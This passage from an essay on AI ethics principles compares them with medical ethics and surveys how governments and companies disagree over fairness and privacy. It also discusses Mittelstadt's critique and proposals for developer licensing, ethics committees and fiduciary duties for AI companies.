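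Hagendorff's table shows which guideline covers which issue, so a more modest regrouping can be counted exactly. Only seven of the 21 guidelines discuss human autonomy, but 12 discuss human oversight, control or auditing. Many guidelines treat keeping people in control of machines as a matter of autonomy, and 13 of the 21 cover at least one of these two issues. If the two are combined under autonomy, safety is counted as non-maleficence and the common good as beneficence, all four biomedical principles appear in more than half of his sample.

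Corrêa and colleagues' categories make non-maleficence look less prominent than it did in the 2019 survey. That survey counted safety and security under non-maleficence, which came joint third. Corrêa and colleagues put reliability, safety and security in a separate category, which 78% of the documents mention, and combined non-maleficence with beneficence. Without safety, the combined principle did not make the top five overall.

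Some results depend less on the grouping. Fairness, accountability (or responsibility) and transparency (or explicability) are each among the main principles in nine of the ten reviews that Papademas and colleagues compared, and privacy is in eight. Non-maleficence and autonomy each appear by name in three, and beneficence in two. The reviews overlap, so they are not independent evidence, but they suggest that researchers reliably find the same four concerns. Of these, only fairness has an obvious counterpart among the principles of biomedical ethics.

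Those four concerns are closer to data protection law than to medicine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, requires organisations to process personal data fairly and transparently, keep it secure, and be accountable for doing so. At least five of the 84 guidelines in the 2019 survey came from data protection authorities or their international conference. Engineers were concerned with safety long before anyone wrote guidelines for AI.

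Counting principles doesn't show where they came from, because a guideline that forbids harm reads much the same whether its drafters were thinking of hospitals, bridges or customer databases. Statements by the drafters, or the works they cite, would be better evidence. AI4People's drafters, for example, said they were building on bioethics. For most of the other documents, the surveys show a resemblance to medical ethics, the strength of which depends on the categories used, but not whether anyone borrowed from it.

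## Where countries and companies disagree

Surveys can count how many AI ethics guidelines promise transparency, but two organisations that make the same promise may plan to do very different things. One may publish its program's source code, while the other may just state on its website that it uses AI.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines naming the same principles disagree about what a principle means, why it matters, to whom or what it applies, and how to carry it out. All four disagreements affect transparency, the most common principle in their sample.

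Some guidelines on transparency called for organisations to disclose source code, and others called for disclosure of the evidence for using AI, a system's limitations or who is responsible for it. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some justified it on legal grounds or as a way to build trust, and a few connected it with democracy. Some applied it to the use of data, others to automated decisions or to conversations between people and machines. To achieve it, data protection authorities and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions.

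Guidelines differ especially widely on who is responsible for what AI does, with different ones listing developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Corrêa and colleagues also found documents, including one from the software company Sage, that place some of the responsibility on algorithms. An algorithm cannot pay compensation, so this could leave an injured customer with nobody to claim from.

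Disagreement about reasons does the least harm. One bank may explain its refusals because the law requires it and another because it wants customers' trust, but applicants to both may get identical letters. The difference affects applicants only when a reason stops applying. If the bank that wants trust learns that nobody reads the letters, for instance, it may stop sending them. The other three kinds of disagreement affect what applicants receive from the start.

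### Essentially contested concepts

A clear definition would end some of these disagreements. If one company uses "transparency" to mean disclosing source code and another uses it to mean posting a notice on a website, each can say so. Disputes about fairness are harder to settle because fairness is an essentially contested concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced that term in 1956 and applied it to ideas such as art and democracy. Both sides in a dispute over such an idea value it and believe they are discussing the same thing, but each thinks the other has misunderstood it. Defining the word does not help, because they then argue about which definition is right.

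Mittelstadt argues that fairness and dignity are concepts of this kind. Guidelines that rely on them hide political and ethical conflicts until someone tries to apply the guidelines. He accepts that vague wording can be useful because it lets people adapt a principle to their circumstances, but he adds that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the particular rules people derive from it. For example, a bank that equalises error rates between men and women cannot defend that choice by saying everyone believes in fairness, because people who prefer a different measure believe in it too.

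Translation also makes agreement harder. According to *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), "fairness" has dozens of interpretations in English, including consistency, honesty and equality, and some researchers claim that speakers of different languages cannot understand it in the same way. Members of an international body that adopts the word in six languages may therefore have agreed to different things.

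The main reply is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel applies John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus" to AI. People can agree on principles for AI without settling the nature of morality, and each can accept those principles for their own religious or philosophical reasons. The history of bioethics gives this some support. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the commission behind the Belmont Report, recalled that its members usually agreed about which research was acceptable but disagreed when they explained why.

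This reply handles disagreement about reasons well, but it does not address the other three kinds. Toulmin's commissioners agreed on specific cases, whereas most AI ethics guidelines record agreement on a word without settling the cases. A Catholic and a utilitarian could both accept a rule that banks must give reasons for refusing a loan and reconsider on request, so the reply supports seeking agreement on rules like that one. It does little to help governments that have agreed only that AI should be fair.

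When people cannot agree even on rules, *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) recommends a shared method for describing how their ideas of fairness differ, so that they can examine the differences openly. For example, a bank could help its critics identify what they object to by stating whether it aims to be fair to individual applicants or to groups, and whether it judges fairness by how it makes decisions or by who ends up with loans.

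### Privacy and fairness in official texts

Governments and international bodies have promised privacy and fairness in documents that differ widely in legal force. The EU expert group's guidelines, China's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* and the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* all date from 2019. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022 and, under a new president, issued an order on AI bias in July 2025.

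| Text | Fairness | Privacy | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | "Equal and just distribution of both benefits and costs", no unfair bias, and a way to contest decisions | A fundamental right, which the group links to preventing harm | Voluntary, but the AI Act has since made some of its demands law |
| China, 2019 | Equal opportunity, and as little bias as possible | The individual's right to know and right to choose | Voluntary; ethical norms and a binding data law followed in 2021 |
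| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | One of a list of values, without a definition | In the same list | Not binding; 47 jurisdictions endorse it |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Social justice, and benefits that reach everyone | A right essential to dignity, autonomy and agency | Not binding; all 193 member states adopted it |
| White House, 2022 | "You should not face discrimination by algorithms" | "Agency over how data about you is used" | Never binding; in the archives since January 2025 |
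| White House, 2025 | "Ideological neutrality" | Not among its principles | An order to federal agencies that buy language models |

The texts largely agree on the privacy a company owes its customers, but governments differ more over what the state owes its citizens. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse any decision that greatly affects them and was made by software alone. But it doesn't require state bodies to tell people about the use of their data when doing so would impede official duties. European law also makes exceptions for the police and national security. But independent authorities and courts supervise most European police forces' use of data, while China's main data regulator answers to the Communist Party's leadership.

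UNESCO's member states, including China and Britain, also agreed that nobody should use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Chinese police use facial recognition on a very large scale, and British police scan crowds with live facial recognition. Neither government would accept that this is mass surveillance, so both can endorse the ban without changing what their police do.

Chinese academic work on AI ethics often cites European texts, so these texts do not form a simple contrast between East and West. In a sample of Chinese work, *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* found 110 publications that referred to ethical guidelines. More than half cited European texts, such as the EU's data protection regulation. Another source, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, was cited by 37, and only 21 cited China's own governance principles.

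Official ideas of fairness vary more than ideas of privacy. UNESCO extends fairness to relations between countries and gives the most technologically advanced countries "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced". Under China's 2021 ethical norms, providers should offer vulnerable groups alternatives to AI where needed, which would help an old man without a smartphone more than a promise of equal treatment would.

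In the United States, the official view of bias changed within three years. The 2022 blueprint addressed systems that put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. The 2025 order instead described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, citing an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. People disagree about whether fairness requires or forbids correcting for past discrimination. Because fairness is an essentially contested concept, each side could endorse one of these texts and call the other biased.

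The OECD avoids such disputes by leaving fairness undefined. Its list of values also includes dignity, social justice and labour rights. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and the United States, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's recommendation, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the recommendation by 2024, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024). The recommendation is useful for starting negotiations, though some of its appeal probably comes from what it leaves out.

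The OECD's May 2024 revision added privacy to the heading of the principle that covers fairness, and added a call to address false information amplified by AI. In 2019 the OECD wanted people to be able to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. It now calls for that information only "where feasible and useful", and separately for whatever information people need to challenge an outcome. This is more realistic for large neural networks, whose workings nobody can explain plainly, but it leaves open what a rejected loan applicant would need to know.

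Privacy and fairness can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias, while privacy favours giving people more control over their data. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this conflict by allowing developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, under strict safeguards when they need it to detect and correct bias.

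### What companies leave out

Company principles cover fewer topics than those of public bodies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, checked 112 documents for 25 topics. Public bodies covered 16.6 topics on average, NGOs 15.5 and companies 12. Governments gave much more weight than companies to unemployment and economic growth. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, misinformation and the hostile use of AI.

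Schiff and colleagues also report that companies discussed ethics in less depth, but their measure averages over all 25 topics and counts a missing topic as zero. Scores were similar on the topics each group did discuss. Company documents were also shorter, averaging 14 pages compared with 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs. The clearest difference is therefore which topics companies omit.

How companies write their principles may help explain the omissions. A single organisation or a small committee wrote about three quarters of the company documents, whereas about half of those from public bodies came from broad consultation. Only one in five company documents discussed in any detail how a law applies to AI, compared with more than half of those from public bodies.

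Jobin and colleagues found that companies tended to emphasise benefits to customers, while many other guidelines mentioned society, humanity or the planet. In Corrêa and colleagues' larger sample, companies most often mentioned reliability (87.5% of their documents), which also benefits customers, while governments most often mentioned transparency (89.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%).

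Recent company principles have similar gaps. Microsoft's six principles state that AI systems "should treat all people fairly". Google, which rewrote its principles in February 2025, promises design, testing and monitoring to "avoid unfair bias". Neither list mentions the jobs that AI might replace or gives people a right to appeal a system's decision. IBM's principles hold that "data and insights belong to their creator", which should reassure the businesses that buy its services, but the implications are less clear for a patient whose hospital is the customer.

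Microsoft could fairly reply that it sells tools and a bank using them should handle appeals itself. Schiff and colleagues suggest that companies may see their responsibilities as limited to clients and shareholders. But a loan applicant is not Microsoft's client, so she can appeal only if the bank or the law lets her.

Companies also prefer problems that engineers can fix. Schiff and colleagues found that companies gave relatively high priority to bias and transparency, for which they can offer technical remedies. In their analysis of justice, Jobin and colleagues found that companies mentioned discrimination much less than fairness or unwanted bias. One possible reason is that people can sue over discrimination, whereas bias can be just a flaw in a dataset.

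Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 8% of creditworthy women and 5% of creditworthy men, and engineers retrain it until both figures are 5%. This helps three in every hundred creditworthy women, probably more than an appeals process would, because few people appeal. But the lender could claim to have retrained the software without doing so, so outsiders need an audit to check. And the five in every hundred creditworthy women whom the software still wrongly rejects need an appeal, because the retraining didn't help them.

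### The regions missing from early surveys

The early surveys missed most of Africa and South America, and larger samples only partly filled the gap. Corrêa and colleagues found seven documents from Latin America but only one from India. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, set out to cover six continents and included Chile, Colombia and South Africa. But these three countries accounted for only 20 of the 521 mentions of principles in the sample, compared with 167 for the United States.

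More documents from these regions might not change the list of principles much. Chile's principles cover well-being, human rights, security, sustainable development and inclusion, which all appear in European guidelines too. Similarly, Yilma (2025) observes in *From Principles to Process* that the few internet rights charters from the Global South closely resemble those from the Global North. The African declaration of 2014 even lacks some of the more novel rights found elsewhere.

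Similarities between official documents are weak evidence that people share the same priorities, because governments often start from other governments' texts. The South African document in Tidjon and Khomh's sample, by the think tank Research ICT Africa, calls on its readers to "define African values for AI". It also calls for protecting "individual and collective privacy rights", whereas most guidelines treat privacy as belonging to individuals.

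A vague principle does less harm in a country where legislators will soon make it precise, so the wording of principles may matter most in countries without AI laws. Yilma describes the EU's guidelines as a temporary stage on the way to the AI Act. In Africa, close to a dozen countries and the African Union have adopted AI strategies, which often include ethical principles, but few countries have passed laws on AI.

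### Human rights law, Ubuntu and Confucian ethics

Human rights law would change the form of the list more than its contents. Yilma, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, explains that a principle leaves open who must do what, while a right usually gives somebody a duty to the person who holds it. The principle "respect privacy" gives police little guidance on whether to use facial recognition at a football match. Under human rights law, a court can ask whether a statute allows that use, whether it is necessary for a legitimate aim, and whether the intrusion is proportionate to that aim, and a fan whom the software misidentifies can seek a remedy.

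The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2020) rejects four criticisms of this approach: that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. The criticism about individualism has some merit. If recommendation software makes public debate slightly worse for everyone, no single person has much of a claim. Another difficulty is that human rights treaties bind states, not companies. Under the UN's guiding principles on business, companies are expected but not obliged to respect human rights. States also choose which treaties to accept. China has never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has never ratified the one on economic and social rights.

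Ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa, starts from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. People who follow it would rank solidarity, which came last in Jobin and colleagues' survey, towards the top. They would also support collective privacy. If ten people from a village give samples to a genetic database, the results may reveal a hereditary disease that affects many of their neighbours. Each donor can consent only for herself, so researchers who took collective privacy seriously would also consult the village.

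Critics worry that a community can pressure members who disagree, and that whoever speaks for the village may not represent its women or young people. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi (2013) argue that ubuntu is largely a project of South Africa's elite and does not suit modern life there. This is a good reason not to present ubuntu as a belief all Africans share. But the argument about the genetic database does not depend on who believes in ubuntu, and a European could accept it too.

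Confucian ethics bases duties on relationships, such as that between parent and child, and judges conduct partly by whether it makes people more humane. Suppose a robot cares for an old woman who is safe and has agreed to the arrangement. A Confucian would also ask whether her son has stopped visiting because the robot is there, since he would then be neglecting a duty to her and becoming a worse person. None of the four biomedical principles directly covers this.

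The philosopher Ruiping Fan (1997) argues that East Asian medicine has its own principle of autonomy, under which families decide together. Beauchamp and Childress's principle lets a patient leave a decision to her family, but under Fan's the family would share the decision even if she wanted to make it alone. Critics object that Confucian roles have traditionally put women below men, and that rulers can call dissent a threat to harmony. China's AI governance principles begin with harmony and friendliness. Defenders reply that the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, distinguish harmony from uniformity and so leave room for disagreement, but this distinction protects dissenters only if the government does not decide what counts as disharmony.

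### What users in four countries preferred

Governments, companies and philosophers often say what people value without asking them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined getting medical treatment, applying for a loan or taking a course, then chose eleven times between two AI systems. Each system offered four of the eleven principles from Jobin and colleagues' survey, selected at random and described in a few short phrases. Since no system offered every principle, the choices showed which ones people would give up to get others.

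Privacy came first overall, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency. Freedom and autonomy came ninth, ahead of only sustainability and solidarity. The preferences were fairly weak. The researchers' basic equation predicts that 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity. Non-maleficence was more important in medicine, and fairness came first for loans.

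The countries differed most over privacy and non-maleficence. On the researchers' scale, privacy scored about 0.37 in Australia and 0.08 in China, where participants preferred fairness and transparency. But most of the principles scored lower in China than in the other countries. Chinese participants may care less about those principles, or they may have chosen less consistently, which would also lower the scores. The researchers' statistical test showed that the countries differed, but it could not distinguish between these explanations.

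Translation may also have affected the results. The Chinese version translated "beneficence" as *ren'ai*, a word for benevolence with Confucian associations, and the German version as *Gemeinwohl*, the common good. The phrases under each heading matched more closely, but participants in the three languages were not judging exactly the same thing. The participants also came from paid online panels, and the Chinese participants were almost ten years younger on average than the Americans.

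Carroll and colleagues grouped participants by their choices. The largest group, 47% of the total, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Another 32% gave moderate weight to everything except solidarity, 13% cared mainly about privacy and 8% mainly about safety. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people in the largest group may trust institutions to oversee AI. Some may instead have clicked through the choices without much thought, which would produce similar data.

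Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers of health systems for Western users can give sustainability and solidarity a lower priority. That follows if the aim is to attract users, but users' preferences don't settle what developers owe to other people. The description of solidarity included respect for workers' rights and a social safety net, but the participants were choosing as patients, borrowers and students. People who label training data for low pay might have ranked solidarity first.

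## Whether developing AI is enough like practising medicine

Doctors also disagree about what their principles mean, but a surgeon whose patient refuses a transfusion can turn to a consent policy, an ethics committee and the hospital's lawyers. Mittelstadt argues that principles have been useful in medicine largely because of supports like these, which AI development lacks.

### Mittelstadt's argument

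1. Principles have influenced medicine because it has a common aim and fiduciary duties, a professional history with well-defined norms, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.
2. AI development has nothing comparable to any of these four supports.
3. So principles will probably influence AI development less than they have influenced medicine.

A fiduciary duty is a legal or professional duty to put another person's interests first, as a doctor does for a patient. A private company's main fiduciary duties are to its shareholders, and its developers have no equivalent of a patient. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decision-making is cooperative in medicine and competitive in AI. A doctor and a patient who disagree about an operation both want the patient to get well, but a lender and a rejected applicant want different things from the same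 credit-scoring software.

Doctors have long-standing accounts of what makes a good doctor, from the Hippocratic Oath to the American Medical Association's detailed code. The codes of the two main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and abstract by comparison. Developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never learn whom their decisions harmed. Researchers have invented methods for bringing ethical values into software design, but have tried them mostly in universities, not in companies under pressure to cut costs. A medical board can end a doctor's career, but the ACM and the IEEE can only expel a member, who can go on writing software.

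The argument is incomplete, because a field without medicine's supports may have others. Companies fear bad publicity, and their employees may object to work they consider wrong. In 2018, for example, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its staff. Mittelstadt considers such pressures unreliable, since the public loses interest and employees who object often face serious consequences. That seems right, but it means the two fields differ only in degree. Comparing only two fields also cannot show how much each support contributes.

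### Profit in medicine

Financial interests can conflict with medicine's common aim. A surgeon who charges per operation earns more by operating, and private hospitals and drug companies have investors. Mittelstadt calls these similarities to AI superficial, arguing that strict regulation prevents medical institutions from sacrificing patients' well-being to profit. This overstates what regulation achieves. It also weakens his claim about the common aim, because a shared aim matters less than he suggests if regulation is what protects patients from commercial pressure.

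Drug manufacturers resemble AI developers more closely than doctors do. A chemist at a drug company has no patients and needs no medical licence, and her employer answers to shareholders. But the company must convince a regulator that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. If this comparison is right, the most obvious thing missing from AI development is a regulator that can keep a product off the market. Mittelstadt comes close to accepting this when he says that AI ethics could count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to users.

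A common aim is still useful, because no set of rules covers every decision, and a doctor who cares about her patient will often decide well where the rules give no answer. Some AI developers can rely on a common aim too. A team building triage software for a hospital works within medicine, with its committees, its shared concern for patients and clinicians who can be held liable, while a team building similar software to rank job applicants does not. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) criticises the transfer of principles from medicine for encouraging people to treat AI as a separate moral territory that needs entirely new principles. Mittelstadt's argument is open to a similar criticism, because he compares medicine with AI development as a whole, although his argument is much stronger for credit scoring than for diagnosis.

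### What medicine had in 1979

When Beauchamp and Childress published their principles, medicine was still developing some of the supports on Mittelstadt's list. The philosopher Carissa Véliz points out in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* that for most of history doctors decided for themselves what "do no harm" meant, and that hospitals had virtually no ethics committees before the 1970s. Medicine's long history did not always help. Under the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, a patient's obedience to his doctor "should be prompt and implicit", a norm that respect for autonomy had to overturn.

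Medical law was more developed when *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* appeared in 1979 than AI law was when most AI ethics guidelines were written. Doctors had long needed a licence, and patients had long been able to sue for malpractice. The Belmont commissioners were also writing for a system of research ethics committees that already had legal backing. Most groups that write AI ethics guidelines have had no such system. Yilma notes that an inventory listed 173 guidelines by January 2024, and that their authors rarely responded to one another. He fears that AI principles will end up like internet bills of rights, which multiplied after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013 and then were largely forgotten. To avoid this, he wants a lasting institutional process that would clarify the principles and give them legitimacy.

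Medicine's long history and its oath did not prevent the Tuskegee study, but Véliz draws a more hopeful lesson from that history than Mittelstadt does. She attributes the growth of medical ethics to scandals such as Tuskegee and to new technology. Mechanical ventilators, for example, kept patients' hearts beating after their brains had stopped working, so doctors had to decide whether such patients were dead and whether surgeons could take their organs. She thinks technology companies have reached a similar point, and calls the analogy between the two fields "quite close", though digital technology is more political and private companies dominate it more. Medicine acquired ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy in response to such pressures, and she wants the same for digital technology. On this view, the field should build the four supports Mittelstadt finds missing rather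 than give up on principles.

### What has changed since 2019

| Support | Medicine in 1979 | AI development in 2019 | AI development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common aim and fiduciary duties | A duty to the patient, alongside commercial pressures | Main duties to shareholders | Some companies have a legal public purpose, but there is no general fiduciary duty to users |
| Professional history and norms | Centuries of norms, many of them paternalistic | Short, abstract codes | Still no single profession |
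| Ways to turn principles into practice | Research ethics committees, with hospital committees still new | Methods tried mostly in universities | More review bodies and practical tools |
| Legal and professional accountability | Licences and malpractice suits | Data protection law and some rules for particular sectors | New AI laws, but generally no licences for developers |

The claim that AI lacks all four supports is therefore less true than it was, most clearly in law. The EU's AI Act and the new American state laws regulate AI systems and the companies behind them, as drug laws regulate medicines and their manufacturers, but they do not make AI development a profession.

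### Not enough, or the wrong tool?

In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), Mittelstadt warns against "a simple copy and paste" from medicine. He draws the modest conclusion that principles are not enough to make AI ethical. His argument supports this conclusion well, and few people would dispute it, since medicine does not rely on principles alone either.

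Some critics go further and conclude that principles are the wrong tool. To support this, they need to show that principles do harm, or at least no good, without the supports that medicine has. Their best argument is that companies use principles for ethics washing, publishing ethical commitments to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing their conduct. Mittelstadt shares this worry, and says that companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act two years after its expert group issued ethics guidelines. The guidelines may have delayed the law, but they did not prevent it.

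The stronger conclusion also fits poorly with Mittelstadt's own remedies. A board that licenses developers needs some account of how they should behave before it can punish misconduct, and principles are an obvious place to start.

Elizabeth Seger replied to Mittelstadt in 2022 that principles have two uses. One is as a starting point for rules. "Do no harm" doesn't settle whether helping a patient to die is a harm, but it starts the debate that leads to a more specific rule. Clouser and Gert's complaint that principles are at best checklists concerns this use.

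Seger thinks critics overlook the other use of principles, which is to shape a profession's culture. When a rule requires informed consent, a doctor who believes in respect for autonomy will make sure that the patient has understood, while one who believes that doctors know best will probably do only what the rule requires. Seger hopes that principles such as fairness and inclusivity could similarly change a Silicon Valley culture that prizes efficiency and scale. She agrees that principles alone should not govern AI, and recommends combining them with binding rules.

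Her account of culture is plausible, but the change can be very slow. Three years after Beauchamp and Childress published their book, most American doctors still seem to have thought that informed consent meant giving patients information. It is also hard to tell how much of the later change came from principles rather than lawsuits. Social pressure works only on people who care what their colleagues think. A doctor who ignores consent risks the contempt of her whole profession, whereas a developer may only have to satisfy one employer. The protests at Google suggest that developers can form a similar community inside a company, but it has no power over the company's competitors.

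### Licensing developers

Mittelstadt finds it odd that we license doctors but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. He would begin by licensing developers of high-risk systems and of public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Véliz goes further and sees no reason to hold computer scientists and engineers in general to a lower standard than doctors, lawyers and architects. She points out that a doctor can lose her licence for having a sexual relationship with a patient, so an ethical code can carry severe penalties without being a law.

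A licence would also help developers resist their managers. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to release a facial recognition system without testing it on dark-skinned faces. If she refuses, the manager can find someone else who will do it. But if only licensed engineers may approve a release, and they could lose their licences for approving this one, her replacement would have the same reason to refuse.

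Deciding who needs the licence is harder because, as Mittelstadt himself observes, people can rarely trace a fault to one member of a team. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023) proposes a licensed profession of "AI Architects" to take charge of compliance and monitoring. An identifiable person would then be answerable for a system, much as an engineer is for a bridge she signs off. However, an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear, and nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose AI model. An AI Architect might have to certify things she could not know, then take the blame for her employer's decisions.

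Licensing also raises a problem for the people who use AI. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) observes that a patient still needs a licensed doctor to prescribe a drug, even if AI supplied the judgement behind the prescription. It suggests several new credentials. One would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output she signed, even if she had been careful. That would encourage caution, but it would make the doctor liable for a developer's mistakes. Another would certify the whole workflow, which is more like approving a drug than licensing a person. This seems more promising, because it would test the combination of doctor and software that patients depend on.

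### From individuals to organisations

Licences do little about a harmful business model. Mittelstadt criticises many AI ethics guidelines for focusing on unethical individuals rather than unethical organisations. An engineer at a companion app can make the chatbot's goodbyes less manipulative, but her employer may still earn more when lonely users stay longer. Mittelstadt therefore wants an ethics of AI businesses as well as of developers.

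Véliz would start by giving every technology company an ethics committee like a hospital's. The committee would train staff, write internal policies and advise anyone with a concern, including users. It could block grossly unethical projects. In less clear cases managers could reject its advice, but they would face worse consequences if things then went wrong, as a doctor does when she ignores her hospital's committee. Véliz wants members to keep their jobs whatever they recommend. Without this kind of independence, a company can abolish the committee. Google dissolved an AI ethics board in April 2019, a week after forming it.

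Even formal control of a company may not be enough. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. The legal scholar Jesse Fried concludes that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted (his paper with Idan Reiter is the subject of Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). A medical board that strikes off a surgeon is in a stronger position because it is outside the hospital and doesn't need the staff's support. An ethics of organisations therefore also needs outside enforcement.

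### Companies as fiduciaries

Another proposal would give companies the kind of duty that Mittelstadt finds missing. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that the law should treat digital companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors, lawyers and accountants. Véliz supports such duties for anyone who handles personal data. The idea appeals partly because consent protects users so badly. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that negotiating contracts to protect their interests would cost users far too much. *AI loyalty* (2020) adds that merely declaring a conflict of interest does little to reduce it. For example, a patient who learns that her doctor earns a commission on a drug still doesn't know whether she needs the drug.

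Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the idea of fiduciary duty to AI assistants that people use for weeks or months. He argues that a company becomes a user's fiduciary, whatever its terms of service say, when it designs an assistant that seems to act on her behalf and encourages her to rely on it. The company then owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour. In one respect it has more power than a doctor, because it alone sets the terms of the relationship and can revise both the terms and the assistant.

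The duty of loyalty would change how companies train their models. Lange sees no conflict of interest in training an assistant on signals that track the user's benefit. User satisfaction ratings track that benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. But a company has a conflict of interest if it trains an assistant to keep users engaged because engagement brings in money. This breaches the duty even if nobody suffers, just as a trustee breaches hers by investing the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits, even if the venture succeeds. The company must eliminate the conflict or neutralise it, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

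Surgeons who charge per operation would struggle to meet this standard if it were applied strictly to medicine. Lange thinks AI assistants are a harder case because a professional's fee is separate from her advice, whereas an assistant may be trained partly to increase engagement, which would shape its answers. The assistant could not set that training aside in the way a surgeon can try to ignore her fee.

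The duty of care would require companies to look for harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence. A user may not notice these harms in her own conversations, but a company can detect them in data from many users. Lange acknowledges that this monitoring gives companies more power to observe the people they are protecting.

### Duties to shareholders

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and Pozen object that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders under Delaware law. A second set of duties, to users, would conflict with these, and Khan and Pozen expect shareholders to win. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of how duties to shareholders can override other concerns. Even if the directors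 had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, he says, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties.

Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this objection misreads corporate law. Delaware requires directors to act within the law, and a director who deliberately makes the company break its legal obligations can be liable even if the breach was profitable. So if the law made Facebook a fiduciary of its users, its directors would have to respect that duty before pursuing profit. Financial firms already operate under similar arrangements. Tuch's argument is stronger, and the Twitter example does not undermine it, because no law had given Twitter's users such a claim. But shareholders' interests would still give a company a reason to interpret its duties narrowly. Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would make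 people complacent about the power of large platforms and less willing to pursue stronger regulation, and Tuch's point about directors does not address that concern.

Some AI companies have voluntarily changed their duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI took the same legal form in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which is otherwise critical of the change, OpenAI's directors must put its charitable mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security. Mittelstadt's statement that public interests do not take priority over commercial ones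 is therefore no longer true of every AI company.

These duties are still much weaker than a doctor's, because humanity cannot sue Anthropic the way a patient can sue her doctor. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic concedes that the corporate form alone does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". To make up for this, it created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance. Ortutay reports that the trust chooses three of the seven directors and shareholders choose another three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes. The trust also nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

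Gioino reported in June 2026, before Anthropic went public, that a large enough majority of the company's investors could abolish the trust. Fried considers this a strength, because trustees who can lose their power will not push investors too far. But a patient would not be reassured to learn that investors could vote to end her doctor's duty to her. The pressure on the trust is likely to grow now that Anthropic has raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

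### A better model within medicine

If AI companies owed a fiduciary duty to their users, it would not protect a loan applicant whose bank uses their software to score her, because the user is the bank. The duty also wouldn't settle conflicts between users. Doctors face these problems less often, since the patient who receives a treatment usually bears most of its risks.

Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, suggests learning from public health instead of clinical ethics. Like a vaccination programme, a digital health system usually affects a whole population, and institutions make the main decisions about it. Informed consent works when one patient weighs risks and benefits by her own values, but it works badly when people's choices affect one another. If enough people share their data, for example, software can infer private facts about those who refused. Letting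 one person veto a system that benefits everyone else would be unreasonable, but a simple majority vote can also be unfair. For example, during the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists at first resisted reporting infections by name because a leak could expose people to discrimination that most voters would never face.

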